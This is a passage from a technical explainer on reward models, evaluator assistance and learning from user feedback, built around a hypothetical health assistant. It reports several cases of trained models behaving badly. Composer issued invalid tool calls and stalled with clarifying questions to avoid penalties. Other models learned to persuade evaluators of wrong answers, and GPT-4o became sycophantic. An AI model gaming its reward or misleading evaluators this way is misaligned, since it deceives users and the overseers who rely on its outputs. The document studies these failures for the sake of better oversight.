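3. An embedding model, which turns phrases into vectors so that a program can compare their meanings, checks whether the other two critics of the same response raised nearly the same point. Only points that all three raised survive.
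4. The reward model sees a prompt, a response and a principle, and learns to answer yes or no. The reward is the logarithm of its probability for "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability for "no".

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the principle "tells the user when to see a doctor", the reward is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At 0.5, the reward is zero. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this number can be interpreted on its own. The developer can also change what the model measures by changing the principle.

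The team chose yes-or-no answers because people disagree about where "slightly concise" ends and "concise" begins. It had evaluators judge one response at a time because written reviews usually discuss a single thing, and because judges that see two responses can favour whichever comes first. One published judge model picked the right answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

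The third step cut about 1.2 million extracted principles to roughly 100,000, or 33,000 after merging the three critics' versions. Looser matching kept 95,000 and stricter matching kept 11,000, and both produced worse reward models. Three volunteers checked 126 examples against the original critiques, and a majority agreed with the extracted label in 88.9% of them.

The yes-or-no reward model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, two tests that mainly measure correctness, while a Bradley-Terry model with the same prompts and responses scored 78.5% and 68.9%. However, the yes-or-no model also received a principle suited to each category of question. When Wang and colleagues gave it "accuracy of information" as the principle every time, it scored 81.9% and 70.9%. Most of its advantage on JudgeBench therefore came from matching the principle to the category.

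The team then trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, on each reward separately. Its score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the new reward and to 47.5 with the Bradley-Terry reward. This comparison changed two things at once, because the new reward came from a version that reasons in writing before it answers, while the Bradley-Terry model outputs only a number.

The rule that all three critics must agree is the greatest concern for the health developer. If only one of three doctors notices that the user's other medicine interacts with ibuprofen, the rule discards an important warning. NVIDIA's reviewers found that lone dissenters were usually mistaken, which may be true of general questions. In medicine, a developer could send points raised by only one doctor to another specialist before discarding them.

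### Choosing pairs the reward model is unsure about

Even a detailed question is of little use if the reward model can already predict how evaluators will label the pair. It is also of little use if the assistant no longer writes answers like the ones being compared, which is why developers collect on-policy data, meaning labels on the current assistant's responses. Suppose early labels taught the assistant to ask about fever and a stiff neck, and nearly all its answers now do. The old pairs compared answers that asked with answers that didn't, so they can't be used to rank the new answers, which differ in other ways, such as giving two warnings or ten. If the reward model happens to give higher scores to answers with more warnings, training will add warnings until somebody labels a pair in which the answer with fewer warnings is better. As the assistant improves, labeling its new responses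 also shifts evaluators' attention to differences between good answers.

Active querying also picks the most informative pairs from these fresh responses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes one way to do this.

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. A reward model with 100 output heads scores every response. The heads are small networks on top of one shared language model, and each starts from different random weights.
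3. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that an evaluator would choose the first response.
4. The evaluator sees the pair on which these predictions vary most.
5. After 64 such choices, the developer updates the heads and the policy and starts again with new prompts.

Because the heads train on the same labels, their predictions become similar where labels are plentiful. They still disagree on unfamiliar responses because they started from different random weights. Each head also includes a second random network that training never changes, which keeps the heads from converging too soon. The heads and these fixed networks together add less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

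One prompt in the experiment asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The heads agreed most on the response pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would provide almost no information. They disagreed most on the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

Labels are often wasted on comparisons between similar responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were nearly alike. But the labels in those tests came from another reward model, and human evaluators may find such comparisons hard. A doctor, for example, might struggle to say whether a good answer about headaches is better than a good answer about a rash.

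The heads also share a language model, so they share its errors. If that model doesn't represent the difference between three days of ibuprofen and ten, all 100 heads will make the same mistake and show no uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues list uncertainty in the deeper layers as future work.

### When a 50% prediction is worth a label

The information in a choice depends on how predictable it is. If the reward model gives one answer a probability p of winning, the expected information in the label, in bits, is

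H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 50%, H is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two responses. At 95%, it is only about 0.29 bits because the label will usually confirm the prediction. Sending doctors the pairs nearest 50% therefore seems sensible.

But Lail's distinction between missing knowledge and real disagreement applies here too, because an average of 50% can come from two different sets of heads. In one, half the heads predict 95% for answer A and the other half predict 5%. At least half of them must be wrong, and a label will help show which. In the other, every head predicts 50%, perhaps because doctors split evenly between a blunt answer and a gentle one in earlier labels. Another doctor's choice is just as hard to predict, but it won't help the developer choose between the heads, because they all make the same prediction.

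Subtracting the heads' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their average prediction separates the two cases. A label gives 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits of information about which heads are right when they are split between 95% and 5%, but 1 − 1 = 0 bits when they all predict 50%. Heads split between 40% and 60% give only 0.03 bits, so mild disagreement is hardly worth a doctor's time. The variance used by Asghari and colleagues ranks these three cases in the same order.

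If the doctors' split is a lasting one, the developer has to decide what the assistant should do about it.

### How many labels this saves

The approach began with *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same DeepMind group. It used ten heads and compared several ways of choosing a pair from 100 candidate responses. Picking the pair with the most disagreement worked very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept selecting responses that earlier labels had already shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling did best. It picks one head at random and takes the response that head scores highest, then picks heads at random until one scores a different response highest. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best.

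In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) use theory to reach a similar principle, that queries should target the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. They prove in a simplified model that the total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of queries, so the average shortfall per query keeps shrinking.

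The strongest evidence against active selection comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested it with direct preference optimisation on fresh responses.

| Experiment | Language model | Source of labels | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano, never retrained; the reward model picks the best of 100 responses | Simulator built on Gemini Pro | Random pairs from the same model | About a tenth of the labels match 30,000 random ones |
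| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion parameters, updated throughout | Simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Labels only on the starting model's responses | Fewer than 20,000 labels match 200,000 |
| Oh and colleagues | Four models with up to 7 billion parameters | Reward models and GPT-5 judges | Random pairs from the current model | No consistent gain |

No human evaluator labelled a pair in any of these experiments. In both DeepMind studies, a simulator scored the two responses and sampled a choice using the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model also assumes. The labels therefore contained no errors from fatigue or misunderstood instructions. The same simulator then judged the final model, so the results show how quickly the method learns that simulator's preferences. The simulated choices were noisy, though. In the 2024 study, two draws on the same pair agreed only 62% of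 the time, less often than InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another.

The tenfold saving in the 2026 study is measured against an offline baseline and combines active selection with continuous updating. Continuous updating on random pairs also did much better than that baseline, so active selection accounts for only part of the saving. Earlier versions of online training eventually collapsed. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal, so that training raises the probability of the better response slightly more than it lowers that of the worse one. The report deliberately omits details that outsiders would need to reproduce the study. Its claim that a million labels could be as effective as a billion relies on extrapolating the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested.

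Oh and colleagues used the fairer baseline but tested a weaker method. It prioritises prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then takes the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the score that direct preference optimisation derives from the model's probabilities. A large gap means the model already strongly favours one response, so the label usually adds little information. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps, which produce larger training updates. With only 10% of the pairs, it matched training on the full datasets. But those datasets were already labelled, so the method saved computation but not evaluators' time.

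Active selection did help in one of Oh and colleagues' settings. Gemma-2B, one of their four models, sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs, losing an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks under one judge. Training on selected pairs prevented this, but selection made each cycle about 20 times slower. The slowdown isn't worthwhile when a judge model supplies labels for almost nothing, but it could be when each label costs $23.

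The health developer should first collect labels on its current model's responses, because the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for active selection. It should then test active selection by having real doctors label both actively selected and random pairs, and count the doctors' hours as well as their labels. A simulator labels every pair equally fast, but a doctor may need much longer for pairs the reward model is uncertain about, and may get more of them wrong.

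## Helping evaluators judge work they cannot easily check

Evaluators tend to reward answers that look right, as they did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. If a user believes that taking ibuprofen daily for two weeks is harmless, evaluators may well prefer a long, confident answer that agrees to a shorter one that corrects the user.

### Agreement and persuasion

The best-studied version of this problem is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these features predicted people's choices on held-out pairs 71.3% of the time, about as well as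 a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

The team then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers, without internet access, chose between a response that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with the user. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. For the hardest ones, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeable response higher 45% of the time. The crowdworkers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so those who chose the false answers were persuaded by them rather than flattered.

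Later work attributes less sycophancy to preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three datasets, including HH-RLHF, and found that the responses people preferred were only slightly more validating on average. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families. Much of it was present before preference training, which often added little or nothing. A developer that improves only its labels may therefore leave most of the sycophancy in place. However, Lambert cites an April 2025 GPT-4o update as a case where RLHF promoted sycophancy.

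*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more persuasive. In one task, 35 people were given a long story, a question about it, two possible answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to choose the right answer. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work.

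| Task | Reward used in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. After training, the story model invented more believable quotations and statistics, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programs became harder to read but passed the few simple tests the students wrote. The students even spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones.

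In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training code. The reward model never received the story, and the language model received such a short piece of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Neither could learn what made an answer correct, so the language model could learn almost nothing except how to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They repeated only one of the three setups and none of the human evaluations. Wen's results still show that training can produce answers that fool careful people, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so. The health developer could easily make the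 same mistake by using a reward model to grade advice about ibuprofen without giving it the user's other medicines.

### Critique models

A second model can help an evaluator by reading the response first and listing its possible faults. The evaluator then checks the list and reads the response. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with a version of RLHF and used in this way on its own training data.

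1. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle bugs and described each one as a code reviewer would. They tried to find bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code. The contractors rated them on whether they caught the inserted bug, whether they invented others and how useful they were overall.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train the critic.
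4. For each new answer, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and picked one by its reward plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it flagged.

The inserted bugs matter because a contractor who already knows about the bug can tell which critique found it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. The health developer could have doctors insert errors in a similar way, by changing a maximum dose in a good answer or deleting the question about a stiff neck.

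CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. On ChatGPT's own errors, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library used in the code.

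However, CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints more often than the contractors did. Contractors who started from its critique caught more real bugs than contractors working alone, and they included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. They didn't catch more real bugs than CriticGPT, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first evaluator had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second evaluator read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. The other three-quarters or so of the critic's complaints made no substantial difference. In a separate check without critiques, second evaluators gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is,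 because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

A developer can adjust the bonus for flagged passages to trade missed faults against false alarms. Suppose ten of 100 health answers contain a dangerous error. With a small bonus, the critic flags 12 answers and catches seven of the errors, while with a large one it flags 40 and catches nine. If a doctor needs three minutes to check each flag, the 28 extra flags take 84 minutes. At $230 an hour, finding the two extra errors costs about $320. That price is low for an error that could cause a stomach bleed but high for an awkward sentence. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would train the best model, because they never compared models trained with and without the critic's help.

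### Debate

An evaluator who can't check a response may not be able to check a critique of it either. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) picks the winner. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. For the health developer, one model might argue that the user can safely take ibuprofen for another week, and the other that the user should stop and see a doctor.

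Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested AI debate on 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about it. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Others questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate and stayed about the same among those who questioned a single copy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

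A coin toss would score 50%, so people who read debates still weren't reliable judges. The five conditions averaged about 100 people each, too few to be confident that the nine-point gap in final accuracy between debate and one-sided advice wasn't due to chance. After a debate, the most confident judgments were right more often. Those with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. Combining several people's independent votes, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss their answers didn't raise accuracy further, which suggests that a developer paying three doctors should collect their votes separately.

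*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller benefit on claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, and one-sided advice reduced it by 1.3%. AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Results for AI judges were much less consistent in Carro and colleagues' study, where debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

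Whether debate helps seems to depend largely on what it adds to the judge's knowledge. Carro and colleagues recount that in earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge hadn't seen, but didn't consistently beat answering directly when the judge could see everything.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps a weak judge evaluate a stronger model. They used AI judges on programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed and defended an answer, and in the debate version a critic could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic made the judge's labels more accurate in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those pairings,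 the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gives most of the benefit at lower cost. Five pairings is a small sample, and results on puzzles with checkable answers may not carry over to medical advice. Still, the health developer has little reason to pay for a full debate before trying a single critique.

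### Splitting up the judgment and using tools

Decomposition breaks a hard judgment into parts that a person can check separately. For example, given the claim "Ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners as long as you take it with food," an assistant could search separately for evidence on whether the combination is safe and whether food makes it safe. For code, a program that runs tests serves the same purpose.

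In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence is the share of valid runs that agree with this verdict.

On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Evaluators recruited online averaged 75.1%, and their majority vote reached 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority reached 71.3%. Sending people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain of 10.8 points on those sentences adds only about 1.6 points overall because they make up 15% of the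 set.

Checking an answer one sentence at a time can't reveal everything wrong with it. The list of eleven headache causes could pass every factual check and still fail the user, because its main fault is what it leaves out. For health answers, the checks would have to include questions about omissions, such as whether the answer says when to see a doctor.

### Help that makes people defer

Jain and colleagues also asked how much of the fact-checker's output evaluators should see. They ran ten versions of the task at the same time, with an average of 72 people in each. The table gives accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences, split by whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right.

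| What evaluators saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| Two opposing cases, each with its own verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

When people saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they followed it whether it was right or wrong. Quotations alone gave them evidence but let them draw their own conclusions, and this was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that evaluators who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it.

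When evaluators were given quotations, their majority vote on the doubtful sentences reached 84.5% accuracy, which brought the combined system to 91.3%. But these evaluators came from the same pool as the earlier unaided group and took part later, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In a third round, unaided evaluators averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. In that round, quotations no longer improved evaluators' accuracy, and seeing verdicts and confidence scores reduced it.

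Researching a model's answer doesn't necessarily protect people from believing it when it is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a GPT-4 model was usually but not always right. In one study, people who researched its answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, whether or not the model also guided their research. In another study, of 192 people, the model was right 75% of the time, and half the participants read arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. The arguments gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy where the model was wrong.

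The cases where the model is wrong matter most for training. Suppose 95% of the health assistant's answers are safe. An evaluator who approves everything is right 95% of the time, probably more often than one who thinks independently, but catches none of the dangerous answers, so the reward model learns nothing about them. A developer that measures only overall accuracy could conclude that an evaluator who always defers to the model has excellent judgment.

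### When the judged model is stronger than everyone checking it

Researchers do not yet know whether assistance for evaluators can keep pace with better models. A stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, but it can also be a better critic. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise and also became better at criticising. They also cite a study of four ways of supervising a stronger model, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as that model improved.

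Their own result suggests that a critic stops helping once it can no longer spot errors the judge would miss, which could happen early if it shares the assistant's gaps. The people being helped may lose their advantage too. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. Some of that success probably came from people answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This advantage will shrink as models come to know everything the evaluators know.

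None of the experiments by McAleese, Jain or Carro trained a model on the assisted judgments. Such training would give the model a chance to learn what the helpers overlook. Carro and colleagues mention two attempts to train models this way with AI feedback. In one, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI preferences. In the other, a weaker model judged debates about mathematics, and the debaters became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge.

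The health developer can at least test whether its evaluators still catch the assistant's mistakes as it improves. After each round of training, doctors could insert errors into the assistant's newest answers, and the developer could compare how many of these errors other doctors catch with and without help. This test would cover only mistakes that a doctor can invent. If the assistant one day bases its advice on patterns in medical data that no doctor understands, nobody will be able to insert a realistic error involving those patterns or tell whether the evaluators missed one.

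## Learning from users after release

A user signal is anything a user does after a response that a developer can read as feedback. A user who reads the headache answer may press thumbs-up, copy the warning signs into a message to a partner, or complain that the assistant ignored the question. Developers can collect millions of these signals at almost no cost. The signals concern the current model's own responses and come from the people who have the headache. But most users can't tell whether the advice is medically sound, and most never react.

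| What the user does | Obvious reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-up | The answer helped | It agreed with the user |
| Copies the answer | It was worth keeping | The user wants to ask a doctor whether it is nonsense |
| Keeps chatting | The answer was engaging | It was unclear or frightening |
| Complains | The answer missed the point | It was right but unwelcome |
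| Does nothing | The answer failed | The user took the advice and rang a doctor |

### From a reaction to a reward

Evaluators usually compare two responses, but a user normally sees only one, so the developer trains a classifier instead of fitting a Bradley-Terry model. The developer logs the conversation, the response and whether the feedback signal followed. The classifier learns to predict the probability of that signal, which can then serve as a reward. The loss works as it does for preference pairs, except that the label is what the user did instead of which response an evaluator chose.

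In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot user would react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the team raised the share to 10% in its million training examples. This inflates the model's scores, so that a score of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. The scores are therefore useful mainly for ranking responses.

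The classifier predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. The team then trained a model on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Giving hearts a weight of 0.1 raised their number by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A weight of 0.3 raised hearts by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%.

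The model had become more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Under the heavier weight, the share of responses with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said it every turn. Both trained versions ended their responses with a question about half as often as before. The classifier was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, which would rule it out as the main reward for health answers.

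A user's written reply contains more information than a heart reaction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes how to turn a complaint into a training signal for each token. In its example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. The method shows the model this objection and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. The signal is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 before the objection and 0.06 after it, its signal is −2.3, while "YES" keeps a signal near zero. The method needs no separate reward model to teach the model which part of the answer was wrong, but it works only if the complaint is justified and the model interprets it correctly.

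### Meta's social chatbots

Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create AI characters and chat with them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, which Meta developed from Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and April 2025 to increase engagement. The team tested new models in week-long A/B tests, which give a new model to some randomly chosen users while others keep the old one. The tests measured engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engaged, and engagement depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. If the periods are days, a user who chats on two days out of seven counts as 2/7 towards breadth, however long the chats were.

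The team couldn't train directly on these measures because they depend on what people do over a week. Instead, after each release, it sampled recent conversations and paid annotators to choose the more engaging of two responses. It fitted a Bradley-Terry preference model to their choices and used this as the main reward. Separate classifiers predicted whether the user would continue within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. The team trusted the annotators more because it could control the quality and mix of their comparisons, while the user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

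Nie and colleagues eventually kept only two classifiers, one predicting whether the user would continue the conversation and the other predicting a thumbs-up. They used both to help rank several candidate responses to each prompt for rejection sampling, rather than directly in reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling resembles best-of-n selection, except that the winning responses become examples for supervised fine-tuning. A flawed classifier can still pick a poor response from those the models already write, but it can't repeatedly push the model towards responses that score highly.

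The team found four faults in the signals.

- **Delayed feedback.** Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. They wait for the concrete answer, so the classifier favours long answers over questions. It would probably prefer the list of eleven headache causes to the response that asks about fever.
- **Flattery at the end.** Thumbs-up tend to come as a conversation closes, when the model is wishing the user a good night. The classifier learns to reward the pleasantries.
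- **Uneven base rates.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between, say, romantic role-play and image requests. A classifier can predict well by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning what makes one response better than another.
- **Earlier mood.** The classifiers relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed in previous turns. A good answer to an angry user would score badly, and a poor answer to a cheerful one would score well.

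The preference model picked the annotators' choice only about 50–55% of the time, barely better than chance, on later, unseen batches of comparisons from live chats between annotators and characters. On comparisons based on finished conversations, it did so about 55–60% of the time. Training on part of a new batch improved accuracy, which rose from 54.6% to 66.9% for the live chats collected up to late December 2024.

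Single labels were good enough for that training, but not for testing. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Preference models trained on one random label per pair did as well as those trained only on unanimous pairs, where all three annotators agreed. When the test used single labels, however, a trained model scored only 1.2 points higher than an untrained one (60.2% versus 59.0%). On unanimous pairs, the difference was 4.2 points (71.0% versus 66.8%). Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in training too, and those tasks would include most of what a doctor labels.

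### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a new version, the team calculated its reward-model win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's response above the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of comparisons on user traffic. Version 12 had the highest win rate so far on user traffic, 70.7%, but won only 43.7% of comparisons on internal traffic. In the A/B test, engagement breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably, a case of overoptimisation.

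They now keep the win rate below 65%, aim for 60%, and treat a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed this rule, and engagement rose again. The threshold comes from one failure in one product, and the same report gives the limit as 70% when it discusses rejection sampling. A health developer would have to find its own limit by recording each release's win rate alongside doctors' later opinions of it. The comparison between two sources of traffic is easier to apply to other products because it doesn't require a specific threshold.

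Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions because it copied them from the earlier turns of the conversations used as prompts. Even after Nie and colleagues removed emojis from all of the reward model's inputs so that it couldn't reward them, the average number per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Training on user conversations can therefore pass an old model's habits to a new one even when the reward is perfect, so the team now cleans the prompts as well.

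Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of these gains came from new drawing features rather than from learning from feedback. Letting characters draw pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, and letting them decide for themselves when to draw was the main reason for a further 2.1% in version 10. The clearest evidence for using fresh conversations comes from a test of two models with the same starting point. The one trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic achieved 10.6% more depth than the one trained on prompts from earlier versions. For this product, users' conversations were most clearly useful as a source of realistic prompts, which paid annotators and their preference model could judge.

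Engagement is also a doubtful goal. Average conversation depth falls when a user gets a clear answer about a headache, calls a doctor and closes the app, but rises when a user becomes frightened and asks 15 more questions. Nie and colleagues were building an entertainment product, where time spent is closer to what users want, and they tracked other qualities too. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But version 7 scored only 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from, a loss that engagement metrics wouldn't have revealed.

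### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Programmers give an AI developer better evidence than chat users do, because they keep code that works and delete code that doesn't. Cursor makes a code editor with its own model, Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on users' behaviour.

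1. The current model serves real users while the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It updates all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through its test suites and, if nothing has become significantly worse, releases it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Simulated programming tasks reproduce the computer well but the user badly, and learning from real use avoids that problem. The rewards are still noisy, so each update needs a very large batch, and a company with few users couldn't copy the method.

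In Cursor's own A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. Some users may have complained less because they waited less. The figures are plausible evidence of a small improvement, but nobody outside the company can check them.

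Composer learned two ways to game its reward. At first, Cursor threw away any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, and Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, an honest attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid command earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In this example they now earn −1, so an honest attempt is the better choice.

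Composer's second trick was to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, which was harder to spot because it looked polite. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favored an edit over another question, so the rate of editing would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward function, but it hasn't published the new formula.

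Meta's thumbs-up classifier had the opposite fault of discouraging clarifying questions. In both products, the reward for a question depended on which responses the signal happened to cover. The health developer has to decide explicitly how much credit a question about a stiff neck should get, for example by rewarding the whole conversation instead of each turn.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder because people with work to do notice when something is wrong, whereas a simulated test just records a higher score. This holds only where users can see the failure. A programmer soon notices that an assistant never edits anything, but may keep an edit with a security hole for years. A patient who is told that two weeks of ibuprofen is fine may notice nothing wrong until they develop stomach bleeding.

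### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

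The ibuprofen question shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward scores the answer that corrects the user 1.0 higher than the one that agrees. If a thumbs-based reward favours the agreeable answer by 0.6, the correction still leads by 0.4, so testing this change alone would reveal no problem. If a second change adds another 0.6 in the same direction, the agreeable answer wins by 0.2. It is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs, because OpenAI has not published the actual reward weights or a version of the model trained without the thumbs, and it called its account an early assessment.

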